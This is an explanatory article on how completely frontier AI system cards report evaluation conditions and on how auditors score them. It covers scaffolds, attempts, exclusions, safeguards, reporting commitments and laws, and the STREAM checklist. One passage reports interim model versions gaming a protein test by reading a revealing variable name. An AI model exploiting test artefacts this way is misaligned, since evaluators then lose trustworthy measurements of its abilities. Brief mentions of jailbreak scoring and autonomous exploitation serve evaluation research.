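# How completely do frontier AI system cards report their evaluation conditions?

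## What are system cards, and what are evaluation conditions?

A system card is a public document in which the developer of an AI model reports how it tested the model and what it found. Developers usually publish one when they release the model. Some call it a model card or a model report, and the three names now mean much the same thing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent example. It is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, misuse, and skill at coding and professional work. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later and covers similar ground. It also has a change log, in which OpenAI records that it had misconfigured a set of health tests and revised the scores nineteen days after publication.

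Researchers read system cards to find out whether a reported gain is real, and policymakers read them to learn what safety evidence exists, but both tasks are difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. They also found that two developers who report the same test may have run it on different subsets of tasks, with different software around the model, or with different amounts of reasoning. An evaluation condition is any choice like these about how to run a test that can change the result. Outside researchers have begun to audit system cards to see how many of these choices developers report.

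### From model card to system card

System cards grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that every released model come with a one- or two-page record in nine sections, including intended use, metrics, evaluation data and caveats. They had in mind failures like those of commercial face recognition, which made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Outsiders discovered these errors only after the products were in use. The paper's main remedy was to break results down by group. Its sample card for a smile detector showed that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other people.

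The proposal already asked developers to report some evaluation conditions, including how they had calculated each metric (as an average of five runs, for instance) and whether they had filtered the test data (for example, by dropping images without faces). Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results. They recommended third-party audits as a complement.

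The word "system" was introduced because a model is often one part of a product. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype card for the system that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta argued that the same image classifier can flag harmful content or recommend posts, so describing the classifier alone leaves out much of what users experience.

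*AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, kept this distinction. It complained that developers often cited the 2018 proposal as their template but varied widely in what they disclosed. Meta, for example, listed the sources of LLaMA's training data with percentages but described those of LLaMA 2 in a single general phrase. NTIA wrote that such differences make it hard for a reader to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not know it.

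The distinction between model and system has since blurred. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described a product that routed requests among several models, whereas Anthropic uses the term "system card" for documents about a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Readers can therefore infer little about a document's contents from the label.

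The tests changed more than the name did. A tester has few settings to choose for a smile detector, which takes in a photograph and returns a label, but many for a language model that works for hours with a set of tools.

### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OpenAI gave Astra 322 specialist-written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The model got credit for a question only when it picked every true statement and no false one. Human virologists average 22.1% on this test.

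In an agent evaluation, the model takes many steps, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and a grader checks what it has produced. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 engineering and scientific tasks that a model must carry out through a command line.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers often set a threshold in advance and treat a score above it as a warning. For the virology questions, OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score, and Astra scored 55.78%. The categories overlap. The virology set is both a benchmark and a dangerous-capability evaluation, and ExploitGym, in which a model tries to turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks, belongs to all three categories.

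### Scaffold, attempts, exclusions and safeguards

Much of the difficulty in interpreting these results comes from four conditions. The first is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A good scaffold lets the model run its code, read the error message and try again without cutting it off early. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), explains in a footnote that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of recent browser vulnerabilities because the benchmark stopped it after 300 turns, and that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

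"Attempts" means the number of tries the model gets at each task and the rule for combining the results into one score. Averaging over five tries, which is Anthropic's standard practice, makes the score less variable without raising it. Counting a task as solved if any try succeeds raises the score, sometimes by a lot, while requiring every try to succeed lowers it.

Exclusions are tasks or runs that the tester leaves out of the result. Excluding a task raises the score if the model failed it and lowers the score if the model would have passed it. There can be good reasons to exclude tasks. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild 200 programs from their compiled versions, and Anthropic dropped 34 of them because the original program failed too many of the hidden checks. This exclusion is defensible because the criterion does not depend on how Claude performed.

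Safeguards are measures that limit harmful output, such as training the model to refuse, adding a classifier that blocks certain exchanges, or passing a request to a weaker model. They lower a score when they interrupt work that earns credit, and raise it when refusing earns credit. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The gap is about two standard errors, so chance may explain part of it, but a reader's impression of the same weights would depend on which score was reported if the safeguards weren't mentioned. Safeguards can also lead a developer to leave a model out of a comparison. OpenAI excluded Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from three life-science comparisons, saying they refuse most of the questions.

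### A worked example

Suppose an invented model solves any task in a benchmark with probability 0.2 per try, and that its tries are independent. With one attempt per task it scores 20%. Now let a task count as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds. The model fails a task only if all ten attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. Its score is therefore

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

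or about 89%, and nothing about the model has changed.

Excluding tasks can raise a score by shrinking the denominator. A model that solves 50 of 100 tasks scores 50%. If the tester excludes 20 of the tasks the model failed, the score becomes 50/80, or 62.5%.

A reader cannot work out a model's success rate per try from the headline score alone, because the score also depends on at least the number of tries and the number of tasks dropped. A score of 89% could come from a model that solves 89 of 100 tasks on the first try, one that succeeds on 36% of tries and gets five tries per task, or one that succeeds on 20% of tries and gets ten. The last two score the same because their chances of failing every try are equal (0.64^5 = 0.8^10). Similarly, 62.5% could be the score of a model that had some tasks dropped or of a better model that faced every task.

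Even when the number of attempts is known, no general formula converts a one-attempt score into a several-attempt score, or the reverse, because tasks differ in difficulty. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If every task had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have raised that to about 96%, but the actual figure was 68.7%. Some tasks were evidently beyond the model however often it tried. Anthropic saw a similar pattern on a set of scientific tasks, where a given model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on two-thirds of them. Readers therefore need both scores. OpenAI gives both for SRE-Bench, where Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four.

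Exclusions are easier to account for when the developer states how many tasks it dropped, because readers can then calculate how much the missing tasks could change the score. Anthropic disclosed that it dropped 34 of the 200 ProgramBench tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% on the remaining 166. Its average over all 200 would be 72.7% if it had scored zero on the dropped tasks and 89.7% if it had scored perfectly on them, which is a wide range.

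### Why the direction of the error matters

Generous settings in product benchmarks make a model look more capable than customers will find it, but in dangerous-capability evaluations, underestimating the model is the more serious mistake. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning or computing time, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI acknowledges this when it calls its capability results a "lower bound" that better prompting or a different scaffold might exceed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, poor elicitation, or safeguards that the testers did not try hard enough to bypass.

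On one of OpenAI's biology tests, whether Astra scored above or below the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference equivalent to 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, drops refused questions in its own tests, which would make the score here about 86%. OpenAI published the raw and adjusted scores and relied on the adjusted one, which is more cautious. A reader given only the raw score would have concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

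No setting is correct for every purpose. Someone attacking a computer system can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so it makes sense to give a model full credit on a hacking test if any of five attempts works, as OpenAI does on one such benchmark. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI counts the model as robust only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts. A hypothetical model that withstands 99% of single attacks would withstand ten in a row only about 90% of the time. But a score based on the best of five tries overstates a model's usefulness to an ordinary customer, who may have no way of knowing which of the five answers is right.

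### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Audits of system cards mostly measure completeness, the share of items on a stated checklist that a document contains. Completeness is separate from whether the tests were good, whether outsiders can check the claims, and whether the model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues say their checklist grades the reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. Similarly, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable the system card is but does not evaluate the models.

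A developer can fully report a flawed test. OpenAI describes one in which the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that exactly one would, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable name in the test environment that contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw and is retiring the test. Any checklist for reporting should credit that disclosure, even though the test's scores deserve little weight.

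Verifiability, or whether an outsider could check a claim using what the developer has published, can conflict with test quality. The 60 biology questions have never been made public, so no model can have memorised the answers from its training data, but nobody outside can rerun the test from the published document either. The AI Research Center observes that an evaluation may be perfectly reproducible and still address the wrong question, so a successful rerun does not settle much by itself.

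A model's safety is even less directly related to how complete its system card is. Safety depends on what the model can do, who gets access to it, and how well the safeguards hold up in use. A harmless model can have a thin system card. OpenAI's card for Astra is long and detailed, and it reports that the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

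## What have developers promised to report, and do they publish at all?

No American law required developers to publish anything like a system card until January 2026. Before then, they published by choice or because they had promised governments they would. Companies made the main promises to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The White House commitments of 2023

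In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The July 2023 fact sheet, which the AGORA archive of AI policy documents reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has only two sentences on reporting. The companies promised to report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use, and to cover both security and societal risks.

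The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is more detailed. Under its sixth point, companies commit to publishing a report for every significant new model within scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations they ran, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It should also cover tests for dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

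The text does not require companies to report scaffolds, the number of attempts, excluded tasks or the safeguards active during a test. It mentions tool use only as something for red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to examine. The closest it comes to a promise about method is under the first point, where companies agree to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures". Read generously, "procedures" could include the number of attempts, but a company could as easily meet the promise by describing only whom it hired to attack the model.

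The text also sets no deadline for the report, and its scope is narrow. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. The September version covers models more powerful than the company's own best. A developer that releases a cheaper or smaller model may therefore owe no report, however many people use it.

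### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, which had not signed the White House text. The UK government had added more signatories to its official page by February 2025.

Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company identifies severe risks and what it will do about them. Reporting on individual models appears only in the preamble. There, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirmed the White House formula about capabilities, limitations and appropriate use, but left out the list of what a report should contain.

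In Point VII, the signatories promise "public transparency" about how they carry out the other points. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it should still share the withheld detail with trusted parties such as its home government. Each company judges for itself what meets these conditions, and the public cannot see how much it has withheld. The signatories also agreed to consider how well safeguards work in their risk assessments, but they did not agree to report which safeguards were on during a given test. The text does not mention scaffolds, attempts or exclusions.

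### What the developers' own frameworks add

OpenAI had already promised more on safeguards in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which committed it to a public scorecard showing the model's risk level in each category before and after mitigations. Readers would at least know that OpenAI had made two assessments under different safeguards.

Later frameworks do mention scaffolds, but in instructions to testers. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, says capability tests should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise says testers should test models without harmlessness training and allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

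The promises about publication are looser. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category and its reasons for deployment, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Anthropic promises to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports, without sensitive details. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical threshold and poses a serious risk that safeguards do not cover. A developer could follow all its own rules on elicitation without publishing enough for readers to tell that it had.

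### The laws: Brussels and Sacramento

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them. In July 2025 the Commission published a non-binding Code of Practice that spells out how developers can comply. Signing the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means.

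A signatory to the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model that poses systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the mitigations, and includes sample inputs and outputs from the tests. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The public summary can stay general even though the Code's testing standard is fairly specific and names scaffolding in an appendix on how to elicit a model's abilities.

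A template that the evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) wrote for companies drafting frameworks under the Code has the same division, with separate headings for the contents of the model report and for "public documentation". In November 2025, METR added a section on standards for model evaluations, including testers' qualifications and the resources they get.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company may put all this in its system card. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe the kind of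 material it removed and explain why. Companies send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

SB 53 sets the deadline that the White House text lacked, but it doesn't list test conditions to report, so a summary that omits the scaffold and the number of attempts could still satisfy it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Much depends on how California implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the state must still decide how detailed the frameworks should be. It describes the law's logic as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while government bodies check it, and says that New York and Illinois have adopted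 similar frameworks.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest promise is again voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

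The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing independently, and have an independent committee of the board oversee it all. The auditors report to the board committee, according to the wire report in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings, even though the signatories said the arrangement would give the public confidence.

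The companies set dates on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor, and a published roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The roadmap is the only scheduled item that outsiders can expect to read, and it covers future controls, not the conditions of past tests.

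The administration has also disclosed little about its own standards. In August 2026 it reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Readers of a system card therefore could not compare a developer's tests with it, even if the developer had followed it.

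### Late and missing cards

Most leading developers do publish system cards, but several important models reached users first.

| Model | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | early August 2024 | about 12 weeks |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
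| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | none | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a developer failing to keep its own promise. At launch, OpenAI said the model did not score above "medium" risk in any category but gave no breakdown. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, a blog post from that summer, records that a "Risk Scorecard" section appeared on the model's web page in late July with a single overall rating, although OpenAI had promised one for each category. The full system card, published five days after the post, included the promised scorecard. The post's author welcomed it but found it light on detail about the dangerous-capability evaluations.

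Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, ran on OpenAI's o3 model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, noted that OpenAI had rated the model medium risk and promised to provide the supporting evidence later. Five days after Deep Research launched, ahead of the Paris summit, OpenAI published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which lists "transparent reporting" among the ways the company was meeting its commitments.

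The other three cases depend more on definitions. Google called the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it would publish a card at general availability, although anyone could already use the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would get no separate card. That defence fits the narrow scope of the White House text fairly well, but it doesn't help readers who wanted to know how a widely used coding model had done in safety tests. A month later, OpenAI opened a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1. The news article *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* reported this alongside criticism of the company for releasing flagship models without technical reports.

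xAI never signed the White House commitments, so Grok 4's missing card could not have breached them. It did sign at Seoul, where it affirmed public reporting of capabilities and limitations, but the Seoul text has no deadline for a report on a particular model. Six weeks without a card is hard to square with the purpose of that promise, whatever its wording allows.

All three developers have since published cards more promptly. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card in August 2025, and Google and xAI released Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 with cards that November. SB 53 now makes delays like those of 2025 illegal for the developers and models it covers.

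### Studies of compliance

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies met 53% of the indicators on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

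A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. This is a serious limitation for promises such as protecting model weights, where a company may have good reasons for silence. It matters much less for promises to report publicly, because a company can only keep those by publishing.

The 16 companies averaged 64% on the seven indicators for public reporting. All of them reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. IBM and Nvidia each scored 86% on public reporting without that point, while OpenAI got the point but scored 71% because it lost others on limitations and appropriate uses. The safety evaluation indicator is therefore more informative than the total for readers who want to know about dangerous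 capabilities.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is harder to score because the promises are vaguer, but a simple check is whether the frameworks exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 published policies, in versions current in late 2025. Ten come from the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not in the comparison.

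Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed what 12 such frameworks commit companies to, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach 54%. Stelling and colleagues concede that standards from industries with decades of accidents behind them are demanding for a new field, so the low scores are not very surprising. Vague wording is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check compliance. The frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The scores are based only on the written frameworks, so they don't show whether companies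 followed them.

A yes-or-no indicator cannot settle whether these commitments changed what developers publish. Meta got its point for reporting safety evaluations, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, describes Meta's reporting on tests for chemical, biological and similar risks as minimal, with no quantitative results. By contrast, Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card three weeks late, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts Google's documentation of the model among the most detailed of that spring.

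## How do auditors score a system card for completeness?

Auditors measure how much a reader can learn about a model's tests from its system card. They list the facts the card should contain, check for each one, and add up the marks. Each step involves a choice, so two careful auditors can give the same card quite different scores. Those choices are fairly easy to see in STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' August 2025 checklist, because it has written rules for every mark.

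### Choosing the documents and the unit

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM in October 2025 to one card each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three auditors considered only companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks, and only public cards for frontier models with enough detail to compare with the checklist. This is a sensible way to find good practice that others can copy, but it excludes every company that published little or nothing, so an average over the remaining cards would overstate how completely the industry reports its evaluations.

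Cards change after publication, so the auditor also has to specify which version they are scoring. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the audit used the card dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after Google published the first version.

The auditor then chooses a unit to score. Wang and colleagues scored whole companies on the White House commitments, but scoring smaller units exposes more gaps. Suppose a card covers ten tests and describes the scaffold for only one of them. An auditor who asks whether the card describes a scaffold will give it 100%, while one who asks this of each test will give it 10%. STREAM mostly scores each evaluation separately. Of its 28 criteria, 23 concern individual evaluations, and the other five, on interpreting the results, apply once to the whole card.

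*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) scores documentation benchmark by benchmark, and separately checks whether each reported result comes with the settings an outsider would need to rerun it. Auditors can also assess single claims. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) does this for the abstracts of academic papers instead of system cards, and estimates that about half of them draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the papers had tested particular models.

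### What STREAM covers

STREAM's criteria fall into six categories:

- **Threat relevance** (3 criteria): which danger the test bears on, what score would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring** (9): the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or a model graded the answers.
- **Model elicitation** (3): the version tested, the safeguards, and the effort to draw out its abilities.
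- **Model performance** (3): the score, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance** (5): how human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison.
- **Results interpretation** (5): the developer's conclusions, what evidence would have changed them, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

The three lead authors each drafted a checklist, building on an earlier one by a team member, and merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people then tested a near-final version on two real cards, and the team clarified the wording in response.

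Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" part. The rules below, condensed from the paper's Appendix C, cover the elicitation and performance criteria, which matter most for evaluation conditions.

| Item | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.i Model version | Say which tested version is identical to the released one, or that none is. If other versions appear, say which had the full release safeguards and which had fewer. | Label the versions clearly in each test. If the test left out the released version, estimate how its abilities differ. |
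| 3.ii Safeguards | List the relevant safeguards. Say whether testers tried to bypass them, or show results for a version without safeguards beside those for a safeguarded one. | Make clear which safeguards were on for each version in this test. Say how hard testers tried to bypass them, or why they didn't try. Where relevant, say how far refusals affected the result. |
| 3.iii Elicitation | Describe briefly how testers prompted the model. Give the sampling strategy (one attempt or best of five, for example). Say whether the model had tools and a scaffold, and mention any fine-tuning. | Explain how testers designed the prompts, with examples. List the tools and describe the scaffold for this test. Give limits on time or text, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. Describe the data or method for any fine-tuning. |
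| 4.i Score | Give a suitable summary score, in the text or a figure. | Print the number in text, a table or a labelled graph. Justify any summary other than an average success rate or something similar. |
| 4.ii Uncertainty | Give a standard error, confidence interval or similar measure. State the confidence level of any interval. | Say how many runs the score summarises. Print the uncertainty as a number. |
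| 4.iii Other conditions | Say whether testers also ran the test under substantially different conditions, and report what happened if they did. | Say whether the card gives the highest, or most worrying, score from any condition. Say whether testers checked for test content in the training data, and what they found. |

Item 3.i is there because developers often test an interim version, which may be weaker than the one they release. Item 3.ii also covers the damage that removing safeguards can do to a model, even though removing them should reveal more of its ability. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

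Item 3.iii is the broadest of the six and covers both scaffolds and attempts. Item 4.i lets the developer choose the summary statistic. McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum to be informative as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than typical behaviour. The number of runs in item 4.ii helps readers judge how much of a difference could be due to chance. Item 4.iii makes it harder for a developer to run a test in several ways and publish only the result it prefers.

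A card gets one point for a criterion if it contains everything in the minimum and all or most of the further details. It gets half a point if it contains everything in the minimum but not most of the further details, and zero if anything in the minimum is missing.

### Marking an invented agent test

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks, so applying it to a hacking test stretches it. The six items still fit well enough to show how the marking works. Suppose a developer publishes this about an invented model:

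> We tested the launch version of Heron 2 on 40 network-intrusion tasks, with its refusal training and cyber classifier in place, and did not try to bypass either. The model used a command line inside Inspect's open-source ReAct agent, with one attempt and a limit of 500,000 tokens per task. It solved 45% of the tasks (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%). With twice the token limit, it solved 50%.

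Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Inspect is a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Item | Present | Missing | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.i Model version | The launch version, clearly labelled | Nothing | 1 |
| 3.ii Safeguards | Both safeguards, and the fact that nobody tried to bypass them | Why nobody tried, and how often the model refused | 0.5 |
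| 3.iii Elicitation | Attempts, tool, scaffold and token limit | How testers prompted the model (part of the minimum), and the sampling settings | 0 |
| 4.i Score | Average success rate, in the text | Nothing | 1 |
| 4.ii Uncertainty | Interval, confidence level and, on a generous reading, number of runs | Nothing | 1 |
| 4.iii Other conditions | The result with a larger token limit | Whether 50% was the highest score, and any check of the training data | 0.5 |
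| **Total** | | | **4 out of 6 (67%)** |

The zero for elicitation is harsh. The card tells readers more about this test than many vaguer descriptions do, but it loses the full point because it never mentions the prompt. One sentence about the prompt would earn half a point.

The last item, 4.iii, shows a different problem, because the STREAM paper gives two versions of its full-credit rule. Under the main-text version, a card earns full credit by presenting the extra results clearly or explaining why there were none, so Heron 2's card would get a full point and a total of 75%. The October 2025 audit used the appendix version, which also covers the highest score and the check of the training data.

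### Settling disagreements and hearing the developer

Auditors can also disagree about what a sentence means. In the Heron 2 example, one auditor might take "one attempt at each task" to mean that the developer ran the test once. Another might object that the developer could have run the whole test five times, with one attempt per task each time, and published the average. On that reading, the card does not give the number of runs, so item 4.ii drops to half a point and the total falls to 58%.

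The usual safeguard is to have two people mark independently. For most of the tests in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, two analysts separately recorded the passages that supported each element, chose a mark and wrote a short reason. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini card because time was short. All three auditors then met to review the marks and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote.

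The auditors sent the results, with reasons, to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. This helps catch mistakes, since it is easy to overlook a sentence in a long document. The risk is that a company may feel it deserves a point because it knows it ran a test properly, even though STREAM requires the information to be in the card. The only exception is that a developer can get credit for sensitive details left out of the card if an independent party vouches for them.

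All three auditors had helped write STREAM and knew what each criterion was supposed to mean. This probably helped them agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that people new to the checklist would give the same marks. The auditors accept that reasonable people could differ on some of the marks.

### Adding up the marks

The same six marks for Heron 2 can produce at least three totals, depending on the scoring rule. STREAM's points give 67%. Counting only fully satisfied items gives three out of six, or 50%, and counting every item that is at least partly satisfied gives five out of six, or 83%. The October 2025 audit mostly used the last rule to summarise its results. All three totals are valid, but a reader comparing figures from different audits needs to know which rule each audit used.

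Auditors can also give credit for each detail within an item. Ten of the details under 3.iii apply to Heron 2, and its card contains six of them, so the card would get 0.6 for elicitation instead of zero. Reuel and colleagues give this kind of fractional credit for partly complete fields.

A card's percentage score depends on how many STREAM criteria the auditor counts in the total. Some criteria apply only if people graded the answers, others only if a model did, and the baseline criteria depend on whether there was a human comparison. A multiple-choice test with no human baseline has 19 applicable criteria, including the five that apply to the whole card. A test graded by people, with a human baseline, has 23. A card that satisfies ten criteria scores 53% if the total is 19, 43% if it is 23, and 36% if all 28 are counted.

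Counting only applicable criteria is fairer, but it can lower a card's score when the developer reports more. Suppose the card that satisfies ten of 19 criteria meets two of them by explaining why there is no human baseline and offering another comparison. The developer then adds the average score of a group of experts, with its uncertainty, but doesn't describe how it recruited them or what conditions they worked under. Three baseline criteria replace the original two, and the card satisfies only one of them. Its score falls from 10/19 (53%) to 9/20 (45%), although readers can now compare the model's score with a human one.

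Every STREAM criterion is worth one point, so the item covering prompts, attempts, tools and scaffold counts as much as the one on how long staff had to consider the results. A card for a multiple-choice test without a human baseline could get zero for the number of questions, the safeguards, the elicitation and the uncertainty, and still score 15 out of 19 (79%) despite omitting most of the conditions that can change a result. Stelling and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their criteria for safety frameworks different weights, but this requires the auditor to defend each weight.

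STREAM counts information only if it appears in the system card itself, including its appendices, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. A human baseline reported in a benchmark's original paper doesn't count unless the card repeats it. For an open-source scaffold, however, the card only needs to give the name. A card that satisfied nine of 20 criteria by itself and another five through linked papers would score 45% under this rule and 70% under one that also counted linked papers.

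An auditor's score can depend heavily on how much of a document the auditor reads. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether academic papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether reasoning was turned on. They found this information in 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts, so an auditor who read only the abstracts would have missed most of the disclosures.

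**Human or automated marking.** Three people spent the October 2025 audit on three cards. Reuel and colleagues use software to gather evaluation records from public repositories, leaderboards and volunteers, and have covered 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. For each benchmark they calculate a completeness score between 0 and 1 from 28 fields. (It is a coincidence that STREAM also has 28 criteria.)

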